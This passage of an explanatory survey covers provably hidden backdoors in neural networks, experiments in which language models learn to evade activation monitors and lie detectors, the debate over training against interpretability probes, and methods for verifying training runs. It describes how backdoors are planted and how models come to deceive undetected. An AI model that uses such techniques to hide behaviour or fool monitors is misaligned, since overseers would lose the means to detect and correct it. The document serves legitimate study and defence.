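Kalavasis and colleagues extend their method to language models, where it hides an entire malicious model rather than a flipped decision. In the released network, a complete honest model answers normal prompts, and the malicious one takes over when a prompt carries a secret code. After obfuscation, no efficient inspector can tell this network from an obfuscated honest model.

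This version also assumes that there is a steganographic function, which can hide any code of a certain length in any prompt, and a matching function that can read the code back. Kalavasis and colleagues don't construct such a pair, but as an illustration they suggest a dictionary in which the normal spelling of a word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit code would then need 128 such words, about 64 of them misspelt, and a spell-checker would erase it. The researchers accept that simple defences like this would stop their particular attack, but expect that modified attacks could get past them.

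The formal definition requires only that the code can be recovered, so the altered prompt may lose its meaning or look unnatural. The theorem shows that the backdoor is hidden from someone who reads the weights, but someone who reads the prompts might still notice the trigger.

This backdoor is also replicable, because the prompt contains the secret code and anyone who can extract the code from one trigger can put it into another prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues say it isn't even clear how to define non-replicability for text. The honest developer would also have to pad the model until its circuit was as large as one containing two models.

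### A random first layer that never changes

In the theorem they posted in July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues manage without obfuscation. It applies to deep networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer compresses the n inputs into m weighted sums, where m is much smaller than n. Each weight is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and training leaves it frozen.
- The later layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that together they can neither stretch nor shrink distances beyond fixed limits. If g stands for these layers, then α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for any two points u and v, with α greater than zero. Training can change these layers freely within the limits.
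- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

All three have precedents. Random compression approximately preserves the distances between data points, and to make a network more robust, researchers sometimes limit how much its layers can stretch distances.

The main result, Theorem 7, states that every efficient training algorithm for such networks has a backdoored version. It outputs a network and also a secret z, a list of n entries that are each +1 or −1. Up to logarithmic and similar small factors:

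- the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, with all their weights, is at most about √(m/n);
- the backdoor's strength is at least about 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β/α).

Total variation distance is the largest advantage any detector can have, however much computation it uses. Strength again measures the keyholder's advantage over outsiders.

Suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 inputs into 100 sums. Changing every input by +1 or −1 normally moves each sum by about 100. But there are 2^10,000 patterns of such changes, so by chance a few cancel almost perfectly in all 100 sums, moving none by more than roughly 10⁻²⁸. Honestly built networks have these patterns too. If Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe, nobody can efficiently find one, or even a pattern that comes close. Snoogle has one because it picked the pattern z first and then drew the random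 weights to fit it.

The two white-box constructions therefore use hardness assumptions for different purposes. The random-features backdoor of 2022 relies on the lattice assumption to stay hidden. The 2026 construction needs no assumption for concealment, but relies on one to stop outsiders from finding what the keyholder has.

The concealment isn't perfect, because Snoogle's way of drawing the weights is slightly more likely to produce matrices in which more patterns cancel. If honest training produces two matrices equally often, but one has twice as many such patterns, Snoogle's method produces that one twice as often. The distance between the honest and backdoored distributions depends on how much the number of cancelling patterns varies among honest matrices. Most of the proof shows that this number varies little when m is much smaller than n.

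In the example, √(m/n) is 0.1. If honest and backdoored networks are equally common, a detector with unlimited computation would be right about 55% of the time. This figure ignores a logarithmic factor that would roughly double the distance. To reduce the distance to 0.01, the layer would have to compress a million inputs into 100 sums.

A distance of 0.1 is small, but the bound √(m/n) is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no better analysis could make it negligible. A simple test adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. In the example, the total averages one million for an honest network and about 100 less for a backdoored one. But the total varies by about 1,400 from one network to the next, so the test is right only about 51 times in 100.

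But an inspector can combine evidence from many networks. If the inspector had a thousand first layers from a supplier that had backdoored either all of them or none, the same test on the combined total would be right about 87% of the time. If the advantage on each network were negligible, as it is for the random-features backdoor under the lattice assumption, no feasible number of networks would help.

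### What the secret can and can't do

Snoogle can add z to any input x and get nearly the same output. The inputs x and x + z differ in every entry and, in the example, are 100 units apart. Such a pair is a collision, and as with the random-features backdoor, anyone who sees both inputs can work out the secret.

The model treats the altered input nearly the same as the original. The secret doesn't let Snoogle choose the output or add any new behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover a model that writes insecure code when the prompt mentions a certain year. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could hide other or stronger forms of control.

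Collisions matter most for embedding models, which turn each input into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists. A system that matches photographs by comparing their lists might treat two quite different images as the same. Collisions matter less for the bank, because a classifier that answers only yes or no gives the same answer to huge numbers of applications, so anyone can find collisions without a key. Reducing 100 numbers to a single score also breaks the bi-Lipschitz constraint, because many different lists must produce the same score.

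Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their backdoor on an embedding model for small pictures of clothing. A simple classifier applied to the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints still allow useful learning. But the first layer compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers. For these sizes, the formulas give a distance of about 0.57 and a strength below 1, so the theorem guarantees neither good concealment nor a useful key. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate of the distance to future work.

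They also tested single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. They used three algorithms to search for patterns that nearly cancelled, and the best one found left a remainder 200 to 400 million times larger than the planted pattern's. These planted patterns cancel more exactly than the theorem allows, so a detector with unlimited computation could detect them. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient detector could, but haven't proved it.

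Depth weakens the guarantee too. The theorem covers networks of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero as ordinary ReLUs do. With the usual slope of 0.01, each layer can reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100. For 10,000 inputs and 100 sums, the guaranteed strength is around ten million in a ten-layer network, provided the later weight matrices add no distortion. With fourteen layers it falls below 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees a strong backdoor, though the backdoor might still be strong.

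Transformers break these constraints. Training adjusts the table that turns tokens into numbers, so the first layer isn't frozen. The usual rescaling step discards the overall size of the activations, which a bi-Lipschitz layer can't do. Text is discrete, as the theorem requires, but adding +1 or −1 to every entry of a token's numerical code doesn't produce another token.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, 2026) and Choudhary and colleagues (2026) claim similar concealment in trained image classifiers. However, Eggen and colleagues say they lack a full proof.

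### Backdoors that inspectors can't trigger

One result directly concerns transformer language models, but it hides a backdoor's trigger rather than the backdoor itself. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights to create what they call an unelicitable backdoor. No polynomial-time inspector can find an input that triggers it, even with access to all the weights. However, Eggen and colleagues note that the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable.

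A backdoor can be undetectable or unelicitable without being both. The signature backdoor of 2022 is unelicitable, but an inspector with the weights can detect it. Anyone can flip the decisions of a model with the random-features backdoor without the key, even though that backdoor is undetectable.

An unelicitable backdoor defeats every method that has to make the model misbehave, including trigger inversion and automated searches for bad prompts. Developers also can't train the behaviour away by correcting examples of it, because they can't produce any. An inspector might still recognise the cryptographic machinery in the weights and reject the model without seeing it misbehave. The backdoor isn't fully undetectable, so a detector could exist, but someone would still have to build one, and finding the machinery among billions of weights may be hard.

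### How far the proofs reach

| Model class | Assumption | What the trainer can hide | Are ordinary pretrained transformers covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, with a signature checker added (2022) | One-way functions exist | Triggers that flip a decision, but only from black-box testers | Only as classifiers, and only against black-box testing |
| One hidden layer of random features (2022) | Lattice problems are hard or, for ReLUs, sparse PCA is | A planted direction that flips decisions | No |
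| Any classifier, obfuscated before release (2024) | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Triggers that produce a chosen output | No, because honest developers don't obfuscate them |
| Any language model, obfuscated before release (2024) | The same, plus a steganographic function | A second model that a coded prompt switches on | No, for the same reason |
| Transformers with cryptographic functions built in (2024) | Inspectors have only polynomial time, and the cryptography is secure | The triggers, but not fully the backdoor's presence | Not for undetectability |
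| Deep networks with a frozen random first layer, bi-Lipschitz later layers and discrete inputs (2026) | None for concealment; Learning With Errors is hard, which keeps outsiders from finding collisions | Knowledge of a change that leaves any output almost the same | No |

### What a proof for pretrained transformers would need

White-box undetectability is defined by comparing backdoored models with honest ones, so a proof needs an exact description of honest models. The random layers in the 2022 and 2026 theorems come from a normal distribution, which mathematicians understand thoroughly. Obfuscation doesn't need such a description because it works with any original weights.

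Nobody has a comparable description of the weights that pretraining produces. Those weights depend on the training data, its order, and many small adjustments. Eggen and colleagues write that a proof for their own image classifiers would probably need a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, and that finding such a description is an open problem. A proof for backdoors added to a pretrained language model by changing its weights after training would face the same obstacle.

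Choosing a more convenient honest model can avoid the obstacle, but the theorem then covers less. Eggen and colleagues make this criticism of Choudhary and colleagues, who compare their backdoored classifier with a specially altered version of the clean one. Such a proof can be valid without covering the weights that training produced.

Besides describing the honest weights, the proof would have to convert instances of some hard problem into complete sets of weights, as the 2022 proof does for random features. But training adapts the weights in a transformer's different layers to one another, so replacing some of them with points from a lattice problem would usually damage the model.

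An attacker could instead plant the backdoor in the random weights with which pretraining begins. If no efficient inspector can tell these weights from honest ones, then none can tell the trained models apart either, by the same argument as for random features. A proof of concealment would therefore not need to describe the trained weights. It is difficult, however, to prove that the key still works after training has changed every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their backdoor could survive such training, and Bogdanov and colleagues avoid the question by freezing the first layer. The proof would also have to show that the key lets its holder do something outsiders cannot.

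To match the 2022 standard, such a proof would have to hold against inspectors who train clean models of their own for comparison. Eggen and colleagues exclude such inspectors from their conjecture, arguing that customers who outsource training lack the data, computing power or expertise to train their own models. The cryptographic definition includes these inspectors because it counts training as feasible, even when a single pretraining run costs more than most inspectors could afford.

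## Do activation monitors still work on a model trained against them?

The cryptographic proofs don't establish whether someone could hide misbehaviour in an ordinary transformer from an inspector, so researchers have tested this experimentally. They optimise an input or a model against an activation monitor that works well, then count how often the monitor still flags the behaviour. When it misses the behaviour, they call the activations obfuscated. Many monitors have failed these tests, though some have passed. A few studies have also used monitors during training to make models more honest.

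### What a low score can prove

A linear probe turns the activations h at one layer into a single score, w·h + b. Adding any v with w·v = 0 to the activations leaves the score unchanged. In the earlier two-activation example, where w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activations (1.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 2.5) both score 1.5. A model with eight billion weights typically has about 4,000 activations per layer for each token, so they can change in about 3,999 independent directions without affecting the score. The later layers receive all the activations, so the model can behave differently even when the score is the same.

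A probe works on ordinary data because its score is correlated with the behaviour it is meant to detect. But its accuracy depends on the mix of answers given by the model it was tested on. Suppose a monitor catches 99 harmful answers in 100. If training then rewards harmful answers only when the monitor misses them, most harmful answers will become ones it misses, and the 99% figure will no longer apply. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

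Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten probes for toxic language to the same layer of a small model, each on a different sample of 500 answers. The average cosine similarity between the probes' directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles, was only 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. Some of this difference is sampling noise, but it also means that many quite different directions can separate toxic from harmless answers, and a single probe measures only one of them.

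All this shows that a low score can't prove a behaviour absent, but not that a model can produce the behaviour with a low score. As Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) point out in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, if harmful behaviour could come only from activations along a single direction, nobody could fool a probe that read that direction. Experiments are needed to find out whether activations along directions the probe doesn't read can produce the behaviour.

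### Optimised inputs and retrained models

Someone who controls training can change the model's weights, and so change the relation between activations and behaviour that the monitor relies on, whereas someone who can only send prompts has to find an input that produces both the behaviour and a low score with the existing weights. A supplier like Snoogle could change this relation deliberately, or a developer could do it by accident, for instance by retraining a model on cases that its monitor had flagged.

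In December 2024, Bailey and colleagues reported that optimised inputs could produce harmful behaviour that a wide range of monitors missed, and that training the model could do the same in some tests. They also reported that more than 70 rounds of retraining one monitor did not stop harmful behaviour from evading it. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that language models could learn to evade a monitor through reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that earn a high reward. The evasion also worked against some other kinds of monitor, but not all.

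Gupta and Jenner caution that even if a model evades a monitor after being trained against it, the model might be unable to do so with its original weights, and prompts written to fool the same monitor might not work.

Attacks that weren't designed to evade the monitor did much worse against it. Bailey and colleagues collected successful examples of well-known jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, and tested them on probes trained without any jailbreaks. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless inputs, the better probes caught over 90% of attacks for the median attack type.

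### Where monitors held up

A monitor that evaluates a whole answer scores each token and combines the scores. Averaging lets many harmless-looking tokens outweigh a few incriminating ones. If five tokens in 200 score 4 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.9, but the maximum is 4. Attention-based monitors learn how much weight to give each token.

The choice made a large difference when Gupta and Jenner trained three models to give harmful answers without setting off a monitor. The table gives the share of those answers that each monitor missed, again at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless answers.

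| Monitor | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 59% | 75% | 82% |
| Linear probe, maximum over tokens | 100% (answers useless) | 6% | 4% |
| Attention-based probe | 2% | 1% (answers useless) | 2% |

In the two runs marked useless, the answers scored at or near the bottom of a five-point scale for how fully they met a harmful request, so there was little harm left to detect. In the other four runs with a maximum or attention, the answers still scored about 4.5 or higher, and the monitors caught 94% to 98% of them.

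However, pooling doesn't stop every attacker. Bailey and colleagues used stronger optimisation, and in one of their experiments the monitors that failed also took the maximum over tokens.

That experiment did show that evading monitors can reduce a model's ability. Bailey and colleagues had the model write SQL, the language programs use to query databases, because a computer can run each query and check whether it returns the right data. The model had two billion weights in 26 layers, and the monitors checked for SQL in a growing number of those layers. The model kept writing SQL that the monitors missed, but the more layers they covered, the fewer of its queries were correct. This held for all four kinds of monitor. For three of the four, covering more layers did not clearly improve detection, so the benefit was that the model lost more accuracy by evading them. Bailey and colleagues found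 a similar trade-off for backdoors planted through poisoned data, where the settings that made a backdoor harder to detect also made it less reliable.

This kind of performance loss protects most against misbehaviour that takes skill, such as inserting a subtle flaw into a large program. It offers less protection against simple harmful text, which a model can produce easily.

Bailey and colleagues also tried a more extreme disguise, making a model's activations almost perpendicular to their normal values while keeping its answers the same, but they didn't succeed. The model's output was mostly incoherent by the time the cosine similarity between the altered and normal activations had fallen to about 0.3, roughly the similarity between activations for two unrelated prompts. They call the result tentative, and a better search might succeed. But it suggests that some of the structure in the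 activations is necessary for the behaviour, and a monitor based on this structure would be hard to evade.

In another test, the researchers left the probe unchanged and trained the model to be easier to monitor. Before this training, getting past the probe took about ten minutes on one graphics processor, and the jailbreak rate was 95%. Afterward it took about ten hours and the rate was 35%, but the probe still caught none of the harmful answers.

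These experiments cover only the monitors and attacks tested, whereas the random-features theorem covers every efficient detector. A better monitor may therefore succeed where the tested ones failed, and a monitor that has survived one attack may still fail against the next. Gupta and Jenner acknowledge that they might have failed to evade some monitors because the optimisation was difficult, not because the monitors were strong.

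### Training with a monitor in the loop

Gupta and Jenner rewarded their models for harmful answers as well as for evasion, which a developer would have no reason to do. A developer is more likely to penalise the answers a monitor flags, in order to make a model honest. The model may then learn to stop lying, or to lie in ways the monitor doesn't flag.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, investigated which of the two happens. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one conversation, a finance chief asks an AI system about rumours of a problem with the company's app. The system's notes record that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful reply admits this, and the deceptive one denies that anything unusual happened.

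Cundy and Gleave simulated labellers who prefer a lie unless somebody points it out, and gave them a lie detector, which was a probe on a middle layer fitted to 5% of the data. The labellers chose a lie over the truth about 73% of the time when the detector missed it, but seldom when the detector caught it. Training on their choices therefore rewarded undetected lies.

The models then learned from these choices by one of two methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each prompt, and training makes the replies with the highest predicted reward more likely. In DPO (direct preference optimisation), the model learns only from the fixed pairs of replies in the dataset.

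With GRPO, how often a model lied depended on the share of lies the detector caught. One model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of its replies, while one trained with a detector that caught 57% lied in 93%. The lying rate changed abruptly at a detection rate of roughly 70% to 75%. With DPO, deception rose only gradually as the detector got worse, and it stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. A stronger penalty for departing from the starting model also reduced lying, and at a detection rate of about 70%, raising it made GRPO models almost entirely honest.

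Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the methods to exploration. GRPO gives a model direct feedback on which of its own lies succeed, while DPO shows it one pair of replies per prompt, which makes it hard to learn what fools the detector. They recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, methods like DPO, a strong penalty, and extra monitors that are not used in training.

The models stayed honest when the optimisation was weak or when they had few undetected lies to learn from. Developers may not want to accept those limits. DPO usually performs worse than GRPO, and Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether such strong penalties are practical for the largest models. They used a single dataset, and their models had at most eight billion weights and already had some training in honesty.

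Their detector also read the activations of the original model as it processed each reply, not those of the model in training, so the trained models could get past it only through their choice of words. *Features as Rewards* (2026), which trains a model to correct its own false statements, similarly computes the reward with probes that read a base model's features. Training can't change the activations that such a monitor reads, but the monitor will miss anything that the trained model represents internally and doesn't write.

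*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) puts the pressure directly on the trained model's own activations. The probe's score z, which is positive for harmful or dishonest text, is the only signal for better behaviour. Each token of an answer adds

max(0, 1 + z)

to the training loss. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5, and a token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. Another term penalises changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests.

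With a fixed probe, this loss fell to zero while the models continued to give harmful answers. The researchers then updated the probe after every training step, using the original labelled examples and the current model's activations. This let the probe track the harmful activations as they shifted, and harmful answers became much rarer. A 14-billion-weight model trained against dishonesty in the same way improved on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of them, and its general ability did not decline.

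The gains in honesty look genuine, because the model challenged false premises in coherent answers. The gains in harmlessness are less satisfactory, because the models almost never refused a request outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one model treated "bomb" as the name of a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from one of the two models, were garbled.

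Probes fitted from scratch after this training still worked. They reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before training, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 before. These results show that the model still represents the difference between honest and dishonest text. But the researchers fitted and tested the probes on the same kind of labelled examples they had used during training, so a probe might miss lies that the trained model still tells.

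### Rankings outlast thresholds

When training does disturb a probe, it often shifts the scores without changing their order much. When Wehner and Fritz added a toxicity probe's score to the training loss, the scores fell, but toxic answers mostly still scored higher than harmless ones. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a lower threshold would restore much of the probe's accuracy. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the GRPO model that lied in 93% of its replies kept nearly all the lies below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but raised more false alarms.

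The same thing can happen when training doesn't involve a monitor. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers taught models to bluff when they couldn't derive an answer from the problem. A probe fitted to the original model had distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Across ten such training runs, the same probe still usually scored solvable problems higher, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its average score for both kinds was now above the original threshold for "solvable", and a developer who kept that threshold would have classified most of the unsolvable problems as solvable.

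Resetting a threshold or refitting a probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour from the current model, which are hard to get when the defect has a secret trigger. In a preliminary test by Gupta and Jenner, a refitted probe became better at catching triggered behaviour once triggered cases made up 5% of its training data, but an inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't supply those cases.

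### Should a monitor ever supply the training signal?

Some researchers think developers should use monitors only to check models, not to train them. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes two writers on AI risk who take this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability techniques "the Most Forbidden Technique".

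Their best argument is that the developer may not notice when such training goes wrong. If a monitor stops raising alarms after a model has trained against it, the model may have become honest or may have learned to avoid detection. With the fixed probe, a loss of zero looked like complete success, and only a separate grader that read the answers exposed the failure. A grader can recognise harmful text, but if a capable model lies about things that people can't check, the monitor may be the only way to detect the lies. If the model had been trained against that monitor, a lack of alarms would no longer be evidence that the model is honest.

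The best argument for training against monitors is that leaving them out doesn't remove the pressure on a model to conceal. Training on answers alone rewards whatever looks good to the grader, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* argues that more capable models may learn to meet such tests without adopting the intended behaviour. Monitors can also deteriorate when nobody trains against them. Wehner and Fritz used DPO to make a model less toxic, choosing the preferred answers either with a classifier that read only the text or with probes. Probes not used in training then had an AUROC of 0.866 after the text-based training, compared with 0.938 after training with one probe and 0.994 with ten. This was a single run on a model with one billion weights, and Wehner and Fritz can't tell whether the probe-trained model had stopped representing toxic content or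 had only stopped writing it.

Checking models with a monitor also selects somewhat for ones that evade it, if the developer discards each flagged model and trains another. This selection is much weaker than in training against the monitor. Choosing one model out of eight can make a rare trait at most eight times as likely, whereas training makes thousands of successive adjustments, each towards a lower monitor score.

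The interpretability company Goodfire wants to do more than penalise what a probe flags. It aims to predict what a model would learn from each piece of training data and then change what the model learns, a plan that drew criticism in early 2026. The essay that quotes Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz accepts that training with interpretability tools deserves its bad reputation, but defends it under certain conditions.

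On the present evidence, the critics are right about fixed monitors. The results with updated probes are evidence against a complete ban on training against monitors, but they come from models with at most 14 billion weights and from behaviours that a separate grader could check. Nobody has shown similar results for deception that only a monitor could detect.

Keeping some monitors out of training, as Cundy and Gleave recommend, partly answers the objection. Those monitors would have to work quite differently from the ones used in training, since learning to evade one monitor can help a model evade similar ones. An outside auditor would also need to know which monitors the developer had trained against, and the weights alone may not reveal that.

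## Does knowing how the model was trained close the gap?

A record of the training run would show an auditor which monitors the developer had trained against. It might also expose a backdoor hidden in the finished weights, since somebody must have put it there. But in the random-features backdoor of 2022 and the frozen-first-layer backdoor of 2026, Snoogle tampers only with random numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues stress that their backdoored algorithm uses the same training data and weight updates as the honest one, and differs only in how it generates the first layer. An auditor who watched every update would therefore see nothing wrong.

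### Why disclosing the random numbers doesn't help

The bank would learn little by asking Snoogle for its random numbers, because the ones that matter are the frozen first-layer weights, which the bank already has. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the random-features backdoor stays undetectable even after the trainer reveals its random numbers. A training log doesn't help either, because anyone with the starting numbers and the data can compute it.

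The bank needs to know how Snoogle chose the numbers, but it can't tell from the numbers alone. Asking for the random bits used to generate them doesn't help, because software turns random bits into normally distributed numbers by a known formula, and Snoogle can work backwards from its planted weights to bits that would have produced them.

So the bank has to control how the numbers arise, before training begins. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this.

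The bank can supply the numbers itself. If the network's first layer never changes during training, the bank can then check that layer against its list. In a transformer, training overwrites the starting weights, so the bank would also need evidence that training began from its numbers. This arrangement protects only the bank, and a regulator who distrusts the bank would have to ask where its numbers came from.

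Alternatively, Snoogle can prove that it sampled the numbers correctly, though Goldwasser and colleagues don't say how. One way might be to draw all the numbers from a fixed public generator started from a short seed. A 128-bit seed can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible lists, so a list that Snoogle builds around a secret will almost certainly not be one of them. Snoogle could still try many seeds and keep the one whose model suits it best. Everyone would also have to trust the generator, and the compromised Dual EC DRBG shows that this trust can be misplaced.

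The remaining option is for several servers to generate the numbers together using a coin-flipping protocol. The numbers are random as long as at least one server is honest. Goldwasser and colleagues trace the idea to a 1981 paper by the cryptographer Manuel Blum.

### Flipping a coin with someone you don't trust

In the simplest protocol, the bank and Snoogle each name a bit, and the coin is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. If the bank chooses its bit by a fair coin toss and Snoogle doesn't know the result, the coin is fair whatever Snoogle names, because the bits will match half the time. The same reasoning protects an honest Snoogle from a dishonest bank. But if they exchange bits by e-mail, whoever answers second can choose the outcome after seeing the other's bit.

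A commitment solves this problem. It works like a sealed envelope, and cryptographers require two properties of it, which Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, define for their own system. It must be hiding, so that the recipient learns nothing about the contents, and binding, so that the sender can't later open it to different contents. The coin flip then goes as follows:

1. Snoogle picks a bit a and a long random string r, computes a commitment c from the two, and sends c to the bank.
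2. The bank picks a bit b and sends it openly.
3. Snoogle reveals a and r. The bank recomputes the commitment and checks that it equals c.
4. The coin is 0 if a = b and 1 otherwise.

The bank can't fit b to a, because c hides a. Snoogle can't change a after seeing b, because c binds it.

Snoogle can still cheat, because after step 2 it knows the result and the bank doesn't. If it dislikes the result, it can pretend that its computer crashed. If the bank agrees to start again once, Snoogle gets the result it wants three times in four. The contract therefore has to treat a refusal to open the commitment as cheating.

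The two parties can flip 256 coins, rather than one for every weight, and use the results to seed a pseudorandom generator that both trust. With the 2026 construction, the resulting first layer will still contain almost-cancelling patterns, as every honestly generated first layer does, but Snoogle will no longer know any of them.

### Buying computation and buying expertise

The protocol assumes the bank knows what Snoogle should run. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as the more serious limit of the whole approach. It suits cases where the supplier provides only computing power. They leave open what to do when the supplier also provides the expertise.

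If Snoogle chooses the architecture, the data and the training method, it can build the backdoor into those choices, for example by including a signature checker in the architecture or adding poisoned examples to the data. Even a perfect proof of how the model was trained would then show only that Snoogle had followed its own plan. The bank would have to judge the plan itself, though it hired Snoogle because it lacked the expertise to write one.

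### Proving each training step

Even with an agreed recipe and a fair seed, the bank still has to check that Snoogle used them. A zero-knowledge proof would let it check this without seeing Snoogle's data or methods. Snoogle writes the training computation as equations in whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime, commits to all the values in them, and proves that the values satisfy the equations. The bank can check the proof without repeating the computation, using techniques such as sumcheck, which can check a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds. In each round the bank sends a random challenge, which a cheating prover is overwhelmingly likely to fail.

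Checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, according to the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Most of the computation goes into producing it. AI chips are built for fast, imprecise arithmetic, but the proofs need exact arithmetic, often on much larger numbers. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with seven billion weights, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and a single graphics processor can do the work only by handling one layer at a time.

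The survey lists step-by-step training proofs for language models of up to 13 billion weights. The proofs for the largest models come from zkLoRA, since renamed VeriLoRA. It covers LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the original model and training a small set of added weights. For models of 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one training step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as running it. At the slower rate, a thousand steps would take almost three days to prove, compared with about four minutes to run.

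These proofs don't cover the training of the original, frozen model. If that model had a backdoor, the fine-tuned model could inherit it and still have a valid certificate.

Proofs of complete training have handled only much smaller networks. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a system called Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes to prove each training iteration of VGG-11, an older image classifier. They say that proving the full training process takes too much computation to be practical for transformers. If proving pretraining also took a thousand times as long as the training itself, a three-month run would take 250 years to prove on the same hardware.

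Liang and colleagues therefore have the trainer prove the finished model's score on a set of test texts instead. The auditor fixes a measure of performance, the trainer commits to the finished weights, and the auditor chooses the texts only after that. For a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token text, proving the main operations took 131 seconds.

The order of these steps stops the trainer from fitting the model to the test or substituting a better model. But the certificate covers only a score, so it is no better at finding backdoors than the black-box test it certifies.

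### Repeating the computation

An auditor who can see the data and weights can check the training without a cryptographic proof. The trainer can save the model's state at regular intervals and commit to these checkpoints, and the auditor can rerun some of the steps between them. These spot checks are more likely to catch a supplier who skimped on the work than one who made a single edit. If a tenth of the steps are false, checking 22 random steps has a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one step in 100,000 is false, checking a thousand has a 1% chance of finding it. If Snoogle tampered only with the starting weights, every step will pass.

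*SciCheck* (2026) describes a related difficulty. Two honest runs from different random starts end in different, equally valid weights, so an auditor has no single correct result to compare with. *SciCheck* reruns short segments and checks whether the run as a whole looks like something the declared procedure would produce. This can expose a faked run, but not the random-features backdoor, which the 2022 theorem shows passes every efficient test.

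Even a short rerun may not match exactly. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that manufacturers leave many details of the order and rounding unspecified. Small differences can build up over a run until the final weights differ. An auditor who gets a slightly different number can't tell whether the trainer cheated. Accepting small discrepancies avoids false accusations, but a careful trainer could then cheat undetected by keeping the discrepancies small.

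*OPEN-1B* (2026) removes the ambiguity by fixing the order of every operation in the pretraining of a language model with about a billion weights, so that a rerun matches to the last bit. This adds fairly little training time. On two machines, combining their results in a fixed order took 13% longer than the usual method. Computing a fingerprint of the model's full state after every step reduced training speed by 5% on one machine and 9% on two.

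Exact replay takes the auditor much more work, because a complete check repeats the whole training run and goes through each processor's share in turn. But it catches even a single altered weight, which spot checks would probably miss. Combined with a random seed set by joint coin flips, it would rule out the tampering that the 2022 and 2026 constructions rely on, provided the auditor can see everything and has the computing power to repeat the run.

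Xia and colleagues mention alternatives that need less computation. Special hardware can certify which software it runs, but then the bank has to trust the chip's maker. Several suppliers can also run the same computation and have a referee settle any disagreement, which works if at least one supplier is honest.

### Saving the explanation while the model forms

These methods check whether the trainer did as agreed, whereas ARC wants to use the training process to understand the finished model. It starts from the idea that knowing a secret can make a hard problem easy. In ARC's obfuscated-program construction, an efficient defender can't tell whether the suspect input is the trigger, but with the attacker's key she could compute the correct answer for that input and compare it with the program's answer.

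Information that is easy to save when something is made may be impossible to recover later. For example, if whoever multiplied two large primes wrote them down, nobody needs to factor the product to find them.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, turns this into a plan. As training adds structure to the weights, a second process would record that structure. An algorithm would then use the record as advice when estimating, from the weights, how often the model would do something catastrophic. The overview argues that extracting all the structure from the finished model is infeasible for cryptographic reasons, but that extracting it during training is probably possible.

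It is unclear what the record should look like. The overview's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine its weights. That description is very short, but using it means repeating the training, so a useful record would be longer and quicker to use.

Snoogle would not write its key into the record, so the plan suits a developer who wants to understand its own model, or an auditor who has already verified the training run.

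### The no-coincidence conjecture

The plan also assumes that there is an explanation to save. A network with randomly chosen weights predicts text very badly, so a network that predicts it well has a very surprising property. ARC believes that every such property has an explanation that somebody could write down.

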